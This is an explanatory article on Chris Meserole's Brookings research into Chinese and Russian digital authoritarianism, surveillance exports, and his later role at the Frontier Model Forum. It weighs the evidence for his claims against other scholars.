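# Chris Meserole's Brookings work on AI, China and digital authoritarianism

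## Who is Chris Meserole, and what did he do at Brookings and afterwards?

Chris Meserole is a political scientist who studies how governments and extremist groups use digital technology. From 2015 to 2023 he worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, where he rose to direct the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. With Alina Polyakova he wrote "Exporting digital authoritarianism" (2019), a policy brief on the digital tools China and Russia use to control people and the spread of those tools to other countries. He also wrote about the AI rivalry between the United States and China, and organised unofficial talks on AI between the two countries. In October 2023 he became the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

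### Career at Brookings

Meserole earned his first degree at Harvard in 2002, two degrees in divinity and theology at Yale in 2009 and 2010, and a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2017. He joined the Foreign Policy programme at Brookings as a pre-doctoral fellow in 2015, moved to a post-doctoral post in 2016 and became a fellow in 2017, according to a CV that Brookings hosts. His training was partly technical. An earlier Brookings CV, from 2020, lists machine learning, network analysis and Bayesian inference among his methods, and in October 2018 he wrote an introductory piece for Brookings called "What is Machine Learning?".

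Brookings founded the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2018. Meserole became its deputy director in 2019 and its director of research and policy in 2020. He later directed the whole Initiative, according to the Brookings page *Chris Meserole*, which gives no dates. The later of his two CVs, whose last dated entry is from July 2020, still lists him as director of research and policy, so he must have taken over between then and October 2023, when the Forum hired him from the directorship. Elham Tabassi, previously chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, became director in January 2025, according to Brookings (2025).

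The Initiative supported research across Brookings on the governance of new technologies, including work on bias and discrimination in AI systems, on global inequality and on democratic legitimacy, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*. Meserole himself specialised in authoritarian uses of AI within this programme.

### From extremism to digital authoritarianism

He came to that field from the study of terrorism. In June 2018 he published an essay on AI, big data and the future of insurgency. In 2019 he wrote two pieces with the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, one on what technology companies needed to know about official definitions and lists of terrorist groups, and the other on what the companies could do about white supremacist violence. He joined the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to remove terrorist content from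 the internet, which followed the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. He also co-led a working group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies had set up to work together against terrorist content. He therefore had some experience with an industry-founded body before he took charge of a similar one for AI.

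Meserole also came to digital authoritarianism through work on disinformation. In May 2018 he and Polyakova published "Disinformation Wars" in *Foreign Policy*, and from 2019 to 2020 he helped lead a Brookings working group on the topic. Polyakova, a specialist on Russia and Europe, was then a Brookings fellow and the founding director of its Project on Global Democracy and Emerging Technology. Their 2019 paper combined her knowledge of Russia with his knowledge of AI and surveillance.

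A biography from the RESOLVE Network, a research group on violent extremism, lists among Meserole's interests the growing use of AI by authoritarian regimes, "often under the pretext of 'countering extremism'". A system that finds and removes terrorist videos can also remove political speech, and a government can justify that use by calling its critics extremists. The biography also mentions his interest in democratic forms of digital governance that would improve security without giving up liberal principles. By the time he was deputy director, he was concentrating on policies that could "arrest the rise and spread of digital authoritarianism", according to *Dr. Chris Meserole*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

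### Two definitions

In 2019 Polyakova and Meserole defined digital authoritarianism as authoritarian regimes' use of digital technology to surveil, repress and manipulate their own citizens or foreigners. In July 2020 Meserole testified on the surveillance of religion in China before the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body. There he defined the term by its purpose, as the use of technology to secure the regime's survival.

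The two definitions usually cover the same things, such as a camera network that tracks members of a banned church, but they differ in some cases. Russian disinformation aimed at voters in another country fits the 2019 definition because it manipulates a foreign population, but it fits the 2020 definition only if it helps keep the Russian government in power. An efficient online welfare service that wins a dictatorship public support might fit the 2020 definition but would not fit the 2019 one.

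The 2019 definition is easier to apply, because outsiders can observe surveillance and censorship more readily than a government's motives, but the 2020 definition better explains why such governments buy the technology. The 2019 definition requires the government to be authoritarian, so a Chinese camera system in a democracy is not by itself digital authoritarianism, even if it is identical to one in Beijing. This complicates attempts to measure exports of digital authoritarianism by counting equipment sales.

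### The move to the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and named Meserole its executive director on 25 October. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* listed four tasks for him: advancing AI safety research, identifying good safety practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and supporting the use of AI on large social problems. The last is no longer one of the Forum's formal mandates. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists only research, best practices and information-sharing, and describes a focus on severe threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

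The companies announced the AI Safety Fund on the same day, with more than $10 million from the companies and from philanthropic donors Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund would pay independent researchers, mainly to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio developed to measure how well a model can help someone with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can now use the test.

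The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management. The money still goes to outside researchers, but the Forum, which now distributes it, answers to a board of AI companies.

### What the Forum has produced

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output under Meserole consists of guidance documents. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. The earliest brief defined "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Later ones cover biological risks, the security of AI agents and whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning.

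The technical reports deal mainly with frontier AI frameworks, which are company policies for the most severe risks. These typically set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then apply. A May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus among firms on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger protection. A March 2025 brief proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept within the company.

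Also in March 2025, the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Meserole calls the agreement the first of its kind.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest product is a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies have had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and the scale is an attempt to supply one for cybersecurity. Ferreira (2026) reported on it on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is inviting comments on this first version until 21 December 2026, according to *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

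Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, bringing the Forum to six members, all American. New members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The Forum is small compared with the companies that fund it, with operating revenue of about $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

### The objection to an industry body

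Critics at the launch worried that an organisation funded by AI companies might help write weak rules for the industry. Fortune (2023) described the danger as lenient regulation "virtually co-written by the industry players" who would profit from it. An expert the magazine interviewed thought policymakers were responsible for preventing this, since companies and nonprofits will naturally argue their own case.

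The Frontier Model Forum answers the objection on its *Our mission* page by saying that it does not lobby. The page also states the facts that prompt the objection: fees from member firms fund the Forum, and representatives of those firms sit on the board that oversees it.

This answers only part of the concern. A body can shape rules without lobbying, by writing technical guidance that regulators later use, and the Forum has sent formal comments to US agencies on standards for testing AI and on the government's AI Action Plan. Most of the six directors listed in the 2025 annual report hold policy or public affairs posts at their companies. In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board with "a range of perspectives and expertise", but none appears in the annual report. None of this shows that the Forum's guidance is lax, but it does mean that outsiders have little formal say in it.

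### Public statements in 2025 and 2026

In his annual letter of December 2025, Meserole wrote that cooperation between developers would become more important as AI development sped up. On 4 June 2026, he testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said he had joined the Forum because society would need trusted channels for companies to share what they knew about the risks of their models. For the same reason, he said, he would not advocate particular policies.

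He mainly argued that the hacking abilities of the latest models should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would climb from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. He made the same argument about AI's ability to find unknown software flaws. An AI system found one in a widely used database in 2024, and in 2025 one project found 15 and another found about 20.

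The benchmark figures support him well, but the number of vulnerabilities found is harder to reconcile with his claim. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. A rise from 20 to 1,500 in about a year is "on trend" only if the trend is extremely steep, although such totals also depend on how hard a company looks for vulnerabilities.

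China came up repeatedly. Meserole estimated that the lead of American models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and he linked this to adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs on a large scale and against the owner's terms. Foreign developers who do this, he argued, gain the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. He offered the link as his own judgement and did not estimate how much of the narrowing it explained. He also said that the Forum's members had discussed how to detect distillation but never how to counter it, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

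He found it hard to keep strictly to his promise not to advocate policies. He asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, urged Congress to strengthen existing information-sharing channels before creating new ones, and called for more action against distillation. These requests are reasonable, and they would also benefit his member companies. He declined to say whether the United States needed a strategy for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the Forum works on safety and security. Some members of the subcommittee wanted to go well beyond voluntary arrangements. Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, called for binding rules and for proof of safety before release, though she did not criticise the Forum by name.

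Meserole remains executive director, according to the Forum's website. The latest dated confirmation is the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), which lists him under the same title for that hearing.

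## How did he describe digital control in China and Russia?

In the 2019 paper, Polyakova and Meserole described two different systems. China's government filtered information before it reached people and was connecting its online monitoring to street cameras. Russia's government filtered much less, but it copied traffic for the security services and used laws and intimidation to make companies and citizens comply. Meserole later added detail on China in testimony to two US commissions, in July 2020 and September 2022, both times about the surveillance of religion.

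### Web censorship in China

Polyakova and Meserole write in *Exporting digital authoritarianism* that a State Council order brought China's internet under government control in 1996, when only 150,000 Chinese people were online. Within a year, *Wired* magazine wrote about the "Great Firewall", the system of laws and network equipment that blocks and monitors the Chinese internet. Over the following decade, the authorities invested in packet inspection, which examines traffic as it passes through the network, and in blocking the numerical addresses of particular servers.

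In his 2022 testimony, which appears in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), Meserole explained how the Chinese government can block the website of a church or mosque. When someone types a website's name, the browser uses a database to find the numerical address of the site's server. The government controls which names enter its database and can require a licence before adding one. If a congregation has no licence, the government can easily block its website.

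Many religious groups have no website and meet on an app such as WeChat instead. The company that runs the app has to censor posts, because the state holds it responsible for what users write. Meserole expected companies to remove more than the government wanted. They often cannot tell which communities the state allows, so they choose the strictest reading of the rules to avoid displeasing the government. He had seen this happen with other subjects and feared it would now happen with religion, since new licensing rules for online religious content had come into force only that March.

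His two accounts of who runs China's system differ a little. In 2019 he and Polyakova wrote that more than sixty agencies oversaw the Chinese web, even after Xi Jinping created a central Cyberspace Administration in 2013. In 2022 he told the commission that Xi had consolidated those sixty or so agencies under the new body, which implies a more unified system. The authorities could act quickly, and in the first three weeks of 2019 they shut down more than 700 websites and 9,000 mobile apps, including some that belonged to the technology giant Tencent.

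### Cameras, faces and scores

Offline surveillance grew in stages. In 2005 two ministries launched Skynet, a programme to build a national network of public cameras. Beijing had 800,000 cameras by 2010, and by 2015 its police were boasting that they covered the whole city. That year the government's planning commission set the larger goal of covering all public spaces and leading industries by 2020 with a network that was "omnipresent, fully networked, always working and fully controllable". This goal became the Sharp Eyes programme, which was also meant to link smartphones and smart televisions. The programme had already produced apps that let residents watch camera feeds and report suspicious behaviour.

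No police force can watch that much video, so the next stage was facial recognition software. The Chinese company SenseTime wanted to build a system that could follow individuals across 100,000 high-resolution feeds at once. As an example of what already worked, Polyakova and Meserole cited a 2018 concert in Jiangxi province where software picked out a fugitive in a crowd of 60,000 and police arrested him within minutes. If the authorities combined such sightings with location data from phones and cars, they could follow people's movements in great detail.

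The last stage was to link these records to people's online activity. In 2014 the State Council announced that it would establish a national social credit system by 2020. In its most ambitious form, the system would combine bank data, hospital records, movements and online activity into one trustworthiness score. The government said people with poor scores would find it "hard [...] to take a single step".

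Polyakova and Meserole doubted much of this. They called the Sharp Eyes target "far-fetched", thought the 2020 deadline for social credit was probably infeasible, and considered the single national score more an aspiration than a reality. But they worried that the plan had already encouraged the creation of tools for judging people by algorithm without due process.

They were right to be cautious about social credit. They gave no example of a national score in operation, and Meserole was still referring to "early pilots" in September 2022, almost two years after the deadline. But in 2019 they also wrote that the early schemes promised a form of control that twentieth-century dictators "could only dream of". That claim was based on what the government hoped to build, and it reflects the system's reputation abroad more than their own evidence.

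*Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025) describes Chinese "city brains", which merge data streams to monitor activity across a city and might help the authorities stop protests before they start. These systems are closer than social credit to the joined-up surveillance described in the 2019 paper, although they do not require a score for every citizen. The AI in Meserole's account mostly recognises faces and objects. Neither the 2019 paper nor his testimony discusses large language models, which could also change censorship because they can assess what a message means, while older filters look for keywords.

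### Tibet and Xinjiang

The Chinese government took digital control furthest in two western regions with large religious minorities. Meserole (2020), in *USCIRF Virtual Hearing on Technological Surveillance of Religion in China*, traced the method to Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary in Tibet, who began a campaign called the "iron grid" in 2011. The campaign adapted a scheme that Beijing had used before the 2008 Olympics. Chen divided towns and cities into cells and gave each cell a police unit with access to the cell's video and communications feeds. Tibetans also had to register with internet providers under their real names.

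Reported protests and self-immolations fell. Meserole credited the surveillance, but Chen had also greatly increased the number of police units and party offices, so it is hard to know how much the technology contributed.

In 2016 Chen moved to Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, where the government had been running a "Strike Hard" campaign since 2014 in response to a series of deadly attacks. Phones, drones and facial recognition had all improved since 2011. Chen set up another grid and added several ways to follow people between its cells:

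- cameras on buses
- compulsory satellite navigation in vehicles
- tracking software on personal phones
- frequent checkpoints, where police scanned eyes and took DNA samples

In 2017 he commissioned the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pool and analyse the results. The platform helped the authorities track where members of religious minorities went, what they did and whom they contacted. This was especially dangerous because Xinjiang's rules against extremism were often deliberately vague about which religious behaviour they covered, so officials with enough data on someone could usually find something to justify detention. Meserole cited an estimate that 10% of Uyghur Muslims had passed through the camps.

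### Religion in private

In the most original argument of his 2022 testimony, Meserole distinguished public from private religion. Governments have persecuted believers for centuries, he said, but before digital technology they could generally regulate only what happened in public, because watching people at home on a large scale was too difficult and expensive. He thought this partly explained why religious communities survived under Mao and grew again once the state relaxed its restrictions.

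In 2020 he divided religious life into four parts and explained how surveillance now reached each of them.

**Organisations.** Authorities used to have to close a mosque or church to control it. With cameras and microphones inside, they can leave it open and punish particular people. Chinese authorities closed one popular church in Beijing after it refused to install cameras. Covert groups are also easier to find, because location data and video can show that the same people keep meeting.

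Companies such as CloudWalk trained software on large numbers of images of religious minorities. The software alerts police when it classifies someone on camera as a Uyghur Muslim or a Tibetan Buddhist.

Networked cameras record religious customs in many more places. Meserole said Sharp Eyes could let authorised viewers access feeds from phones and smart televisions, including those inside homes.

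**Belief** was once the hardest part to monitor, because doing so requires access to private speech and writing. Officials can now read WeChat messages and make people install software that logs what they store on their phones or look at online. They have detained people merely for texting verses of the Quran.

Meserole said the accuracy of the software for classifying people by ethnicity was "likely poor", though he gave no figures. Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes when looking for a small group. If one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur and the software is right 95% of the time, it will wrongly flag about 50 other people for every Uyghur it correctly flags. Poor accuracy therefore does little to protect Uyghurs, and it exposes many others to police attention.

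His evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. He cited detentions over Quran verses, and in 2022 he added Hui Muslims jailed for creating WeChat groups to discuss the Quran. He said the technology allows the state to watch and listen to prayers through a television, but he gave no case of this happening. He argued that the possibility alone does harm, since people who believe the state can watch them may stop praying. He acknowledged that China was still far from eradicating unlicensed religious activity.

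### How much depends on the technology?

Some scholars think that China's control rests mainly on police and informers, with technology supporting them. Emile Dirks, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, supported part of this view when he testified at the same 2022 hearing as Meserole. Chinese police keep databases of people who practise banned faiths, such as Falun Gong. If someone listed shows a national identity card at a hotel, the local police receive an alert. But Dirks said that police cannot control believers through digital surveillance alone, so officials also visit them at home. They offer welfare to those who might give up their faith, look for signs of worship, and add what they learn to the databases.

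Weber disagrees, concluding that China is unusual for its technology, not for the size of its security forces. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 counting part-time spies and regular informers. China had about two million uniformed police a decade ago, slightly less than one for every 700 people. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Chinese figure leaves out informers and secret police. A national average is also a poor guide to Tibet and Xinjiang, where Chen greatly expanded the police.

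The East German figures also bear on Meserole's argument about private religion. East Germany reached deep into private life without digital technology, but it needed an enormous number of people to do it. His argument is therefore best understood as a claim that digital tools let a state watch private life with far fewer people, although it still needs some to enforce its rules in person.

### Russia: copying traffic and pressing companies

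Russia came late to internet control, and Polyakova and Meserole described its methods as relatively low-tech. The main tool was SORM, which the Soviet KGB had developed to monitor telephone calls. By 1998 the government was adapting it to the internet, and by 2015 a third version covered all telecommunications. Providers must install SORM equipment that sends a copy of the traffic on their networks to the security services. The companies do not know which data the state is collecting or who else receives it.

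SORM lets the state monitor communications but not block them, and encryption limits what the security services can read. Russia passed laws meant to fill these gaps. In 2013 several agencies gained the power to block content without a court order. The Yarovaya amendments of 2016, a package of security laws, required telecoms and internet companies to store user data for three years and give the security services access to encrypted messages. Other laws restricted anonymity on social media and allowed the government to label media organisations with foreign funding "foreign agents".

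Polyakova and Meserole thought these laws worked partly through fear. Little was known about what the intelligence agencies did with the data, but collecting it gave the state a way to intimidate companies and civil society. Partly because of cost, the government spent more on targeting particular people than on filtering everything. Plans for full electronic surveillance were so uncertain that estimates of its cost ranged from about $2 billion to $150 billion a year.

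"Low-tech" did not fully describe Russia's model even in 2019, when Moscow already had about 170,000 cameras, at least 105,000 of them with facial recognition from the Russian company NtechLab.

### The Telegram block and the "sovereign internet" law

The best evidence for Russia's weakness was its attempt to block Telegram, a messaging app founded by the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov. Telegram refused to give the government access to encrypted data, and in April 2018 the authorities ordered a block. Telegram then routed its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so Roskomnadzor, the media regulator, could stop it only by blocking IP addresses that many other services also used. Roskomnadzor blocked at least 18 million, disrupting banks, transport and news sites. Telegram kept working, and people demonstrated in its support. The regulator later lifted the ban, saying that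 Durov had agreed to help it fight terrorism and extremism.

By then Russia had a new "sovereign internet" law, which Vladimir Putin signed in May 2019 and which took effect that November. It required internet providers to install state-supplied equipment that would block banned sites automatically, and allowed Roskomnadzor to take central control of the network in a crisis. Traffic would run through domestic exchanges, and Russia would create its own version of the database that turns website names into addresses. In principle the government could then cut all or part of the country off from the global internet while services inside Russia kept working.

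Polyakova and Meserole doubted that this would succeed. They wrote that the law would be "costly if not impossible" to implement because Russia was so well connected to the rest of the world. But they thought the law could weaken virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around blocks by sending a user's encrypted traffic through a server elsewhere.

### Russian blocking since 2019

The law has mattered more than they expected. Nearly all Russian internet providers now have the state's filtering equipment, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025). The equipment can recognise types of traffic as well as addresses, which helps the government avoid the mistake it made with Telegram. It has also made censorship more secretive. Providers used to block sites from an official list, but Roskomnadzor can now block or slow a service centrally without listing it.

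The regulator first acknowledged using the equipment in this way in 2021, when it slowed down Twitter. It blocked Twitter, Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and YouTube began to slow down in July 2024. The results still varied between regions and providers. Human Rights Watch thought the state might not have achieved the law's stated purpose of a Russian internet that could run independently, so the doubts raised about that in 2019 may still be right.

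Russia tightened its controls sharply in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that in February Roskomnadzor confirmed it was gradually restricting Telegram and said it had blocked 469 VPN services. At least 13 sites, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from the national database of website names. The government was also pushing people towards MAX, a messaging app owned by VK, which has close ties to the state. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) reports that the government partially shut down mobile internet in Moscow and St Petersburg in March.

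Russia has continued to pressure companies, as Polyakova and Meserole described, alongside the filtering. Russian investigators charged Durov in absentia with aiding terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026).

Some places now have a much stricter system, the whitelist, which blocks all but approved sites. In 2025 experts told Human Rights Watch that the authorities could do this but were not yet doing so. By October 2026, according to Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026), a man who travelled widely for work said that mobile internet in several smaller places ran "strictly on 'whitelists'". The VPN provider Amnezia counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. It also said that the state's filters now identified VPNs by combining clues such as the size and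 timing of data packets. Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is not alone in reporting tighter controls. According to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026), ten VPN services complained of new restrictions in a single week after the September vote.

Many Russians have found ways around the blocks. The five most popular VPNs had 9.2 million downloads from Google's app store in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026), a Reuters report in Ynetnews. The restrictions have disrupted banking and transport, as they did in 2018.

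Reports of messaging app use in Russia conflict. CNews (2026) reported in *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp\* рвануло вверх* that Telegram's monthly users on Android phones in Russia rose from 91 million to 114 million between September 2025 and September 2026, while WhatsApp's fell from 82 million to 57.9 million. But in June, Antipov reported large falls for both apps in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026). Differences in measurement may explain some of the conflict, since CNews counts anyone who uses an app at least once a month, including people who have cut back from daily use to an occasional message. The figures suggest that Russia can make a popular app much harder to use but still struggles to remove it.

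### Was Russia copying China?

Polyakova and Meserole wrote that Russia's plans for a sovereign internet were "based on the Chinese model". Maria Repnikova, who studies political communication in both countries, gave a different account in a January 2020 interview with Noubel, *Is Russia getting its model for digital authoritarianism from China?* She said the Russian government's case for controlling the internet had largely developed at home, from laws against extremism that officials had used against newspapers and broadcasters in the 2000s. Tension with the West later strengthened it. She said China also used internet sovereignty to protect its own technology companies, an argument she found less prominent in Russia. She expected the new Russian law to rely on cruder tools than China's constant monitoring and filtering.

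The two views are partly compatible, since Repnikova mainly explained how Russia justified its controls, while the 2019 paper described the system Russia wanted to build. Later events also suggest a motive other than imitation. Russia turned to whitelists largely because it had failed to make more flexible controls work, according to Re: Russia's *Whitelists For Dark Times* (2025). New Eastern Europe (2025) describes the whitelist as the beginnings of a Great Firewall, but a whitelist is harsher in one respect, because it blocks any site the state has not approved.

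The countries also started from different positions. China imposed its controls when 150,000 people were online, while YouTube had more than 95 million Russian users a month when Russia began to slow it down.

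## Do China and Russia export digital authoritarianism?

Companies from both countries sell surveillance equipment abroad, and some governments have copied Chinese or Russian internet laws. It is less clear that China wants other countries to adopt its political system, or that the equipment makes the governments that buy it more repressive.

Polyakova and Meserole wrote in 2019 that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems, and that at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led training on "new media" or "information management". They also wrote that every former Soviet republic except the Baltic states, Armenia and Georgia had at some point adopted parts of the Russian model, including the SORM interception system. They expected demand for Chinese technology to grow as it became better and cheaper. But they thought Russia's model might be more adaptable in the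 long run, because it does not need a national firewall and most governments have resources closer to Russia's than to China's.

### A Chinese system in Ecuador

Ecuador installed a monitoring system called ECU 911 in 2011. The Chinese state-owned company CEIEC built the network and Huawei provided the equipment, according to *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022). By 2019 the government had 4,300 cameras and was passing their footage to the intelligence services. Polyakova and Meserole used Ecuador as their example of a government applying, and sometimes abusing, technology made for China's political system.

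Greitens (2020) reports in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that Ecuadorian officials said they wanted the system to control crime. The companies present Ecuador in their marketing as a success in reducing crime, while critics cite it as a case of political surveillance. As Greitens points out, both could be true, since the same cameras can make streets safer and help a government follow its opponents.

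A new administration took office in 2017, began investigating the abuses and opened its records to the *New York Times*. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2020) argues in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* that this shows how voters and democratic institutions can reject excessive surveillance. But an investigation does not remove the cameras, and a later government could misuse them again.

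### A Russian-style system in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has a copy of SORM that can inspect the contents of internet traffic, in line with Russian standards. In 2018 its National Security Committee brought in technical rules that gave the government real-time access to operators' networks. The authorities also used the law to put pressure on the media, as Russia does. Two online news outlets faced criminal charges of spreading false information after a former senior official complained about their stories on corruption, according to *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018), a report for the American democracy group Freedom House.

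Kazakhstan combines Russian-style interception with Chinese equipment. Peterson and Hoffman list it among the countries that buy from Hikvision and Huawei. Kazakhstan was part of the Soviet Union, where SORM began, so shared history may explain its system's resemblance to Russia's as well as any recent Russian effort to promote SORM.

Two Russian companies, Protei and Peter-Service, have been the main suppliers of SORM equipment since the early 2010s. Protei's customers include telecoms companies in Iraq, Qatar, Mexico and Venezuela. Peter-Service has customers in Georgia, which Polyakova and Meserole said had not adopted the Russian model. A sale by a Russian supplier is therefore poor evidence that the buyer's country has adopted that model.

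Their forecast about Russia's cheaper model has some support. Laws cost little to copy. A 2018 Egyptian law requires social media users with more than 5,000 followers to get a licence, a tactic that Shahbaz says Russia pioneered with its 2014 law on bloggers. Disinformation is cheap too, and Weiss mentions social media operations in Sudan, Libya, the Central African Republic, Madagascar and Mozambique that had links to Russian organisations. But Russia has since turned to heavy filtering, so it no longer uses at home the low-tech system that was expected to spread.

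### From 18 countries to "over 80"

In September 2022, Meserole told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that China had sold its surveillance technology to more than 80 countries. That number and the 2019 figure of 18 measure different things, so they don't show a fourfold increase in three years.

Note 58 of the 2019 paper cites the Freedom House report for both the 18 countries and the 36 governments. Shahbaz studied only 65 countries, which together had 87% of the world's internet users. In 18 of them, Chinese companies were supplying systems that combined AI with facial recognition. According to a table in the report's booklet, the count covers events from January 2017 to the booklet's publication in October 2018. In a separate count, Chinese companies had installed internet or mobile network equipment in 38 of the 65 countries.

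The 2019 paper also slightly changed the meaning of the training figure by saying that 36 governments had held Chinese-led training. China had hosted people from 36 countries, including journalists and other prominent media figures as well as officials. China's foreign ministry rejected the whole report. Its spokesman, Lu Kang, called the claims "without basis, unprofessional, irresponsible", according to DW.

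Meserole cited a 2021 CSET article by Dahlia Peterson, *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, for the figure of more than 80. The article is about surveillance inside China and mentions exports to more than 80 countries only in passing. The number probably comes from Greitens, whose team had found Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019.

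Greitens's team searched company, government and media reports in four languages. They counted a country only if it had a platform, meaning a system that combines sources such as police records, camera feeds and licence plate readers, usually in a command centre. A city that had only bought Hikvision cameras did not qualify. Meserole used the figure more loosely, for sales of "everything from computer vision to deep packet inspection".

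The two counts therefore cannot show growth, because one covers 65 countries over less than two years and the other covers the whole world over twelve years. If the second figure does come from Greitens, it also describes the situation in 2019, the year Polyakova and Meserole published the figure of 18, so most of the apparent increase would have happened before their paper came out.

Greitens's own data are better evidence of growth, because most of the 80 countries adopted their platforms in the last few years of the period. But her total is cumulative, so it would not fall if a country stopped using its system. Other researchers' counts from 2019 were 43 and 52 countries. Huawei said in its 2018 annual report that its "safe city" systems served more than 100 countries and regions, but it refused to give Greitens a list. She thought the true number was between the researchers' counts and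 the company's.

### Who else sells surveillance technology?

China is a very large supplier of surveillance tools. Two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, have about 34% of the world market for surveillance cameras, according to USAGM's *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*. But companies in the United States, Israel, Russia, Europe, Japan and South Korea also make surveillance tools, and some have sold them to repressive governments. Peterson and Hoffman describe how Muammar Gaddafi's agents in Libya spied on journalists with technology from the French company Amesys. Bahrain probably used German technology to intercept the messages of activists whom it then detained and abused.

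Many governments buy from several countries at once. Saudi Arabia has used Huawei, the American companies Google and Amazon, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC, according to research that Weiss cites. If China stopped selling, these governments could probably turn to their other suppliers, though they might have to pay more. Chinese companies often offer discounts or free equipment in Latin America.

Peterson and Hoffman nevertheless consider Chinese exports more dangerous, because Chinese companies often design their products for coercion. In 2017 China's police ministry issued facial recognition guidelines that called for systems to detect Uyghurs. Foreign customers can also help improve the technology. Under a deal with CloudWalk, Zimbabwe agreed to send data on millions of its people to China, where the company would use it to train software to recognise darker-skinned faces. Better software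 could help police in China or in other countries that buy it.

### Does China want to spread its system?

Polyakova and Meserole argued that Beijing valued technology exports for foreign policy as well as for profit. It promoted these exports through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme for financing infrastructure abroad, and hoped to gain influence at the West's expense. In a footnote, they were more cautious, writing that whether China saw technology mainly as a route to strategic gain was "less straightforward" and mentioning a continuing debate about whether China wanted to expand its ideology.

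There is good evidence that the Chinese state supports the sales. During Xi Jinping's visit to Manila in November 2018, the two governments agreed that Huawei and a Chinese construction company would build a system of 12,000 cameras in the Philippines. A Chinese state bank was to lend about 94% of the money. Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt its platforms, but countries with high crime rates were too. The officials who choose the systems are often mayors or provincial governors who want less crime and more investment. She concluded that Chinese supply and local demand both mattered.

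The evidence that China wants to spread its political system is more mixed. Xi said in 2017 that China's model offered "a new option" for other countries. The same year, China held a two-week seminar on managing cyberspace for officials from Belt and Road countries, who visited a company whose products monitored negative public opinion in real time. Shahbaz thought China was trying to create a network of countries that would follow its lead on internet policy. He noted that Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law very similar to China's in 2018, a year after its officials attended Chinese training.

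The order of events does not prove that the training produced the law, and Shahbaz acknowledged that what happened at the seminars was often unclear. Weiss cites research by Maria Repnikova, who found that Chinese trainings were meant more to show off China's success than to teach its methods. Weiss thinks China wants a world in which autocracies can survive, which does not require turning other countries into copies of itself. In her view, local politics influences who wants these tools and how they use them more than Chinese strategy does.

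Her account fits the evidence better than the idea of a Chinese campaign to convert other governments, but a company that sells a police platform purely for profit can still help a dictator. Greitens similarly argues that the technology's effects matter more for democracy than China's reasons for selling it.

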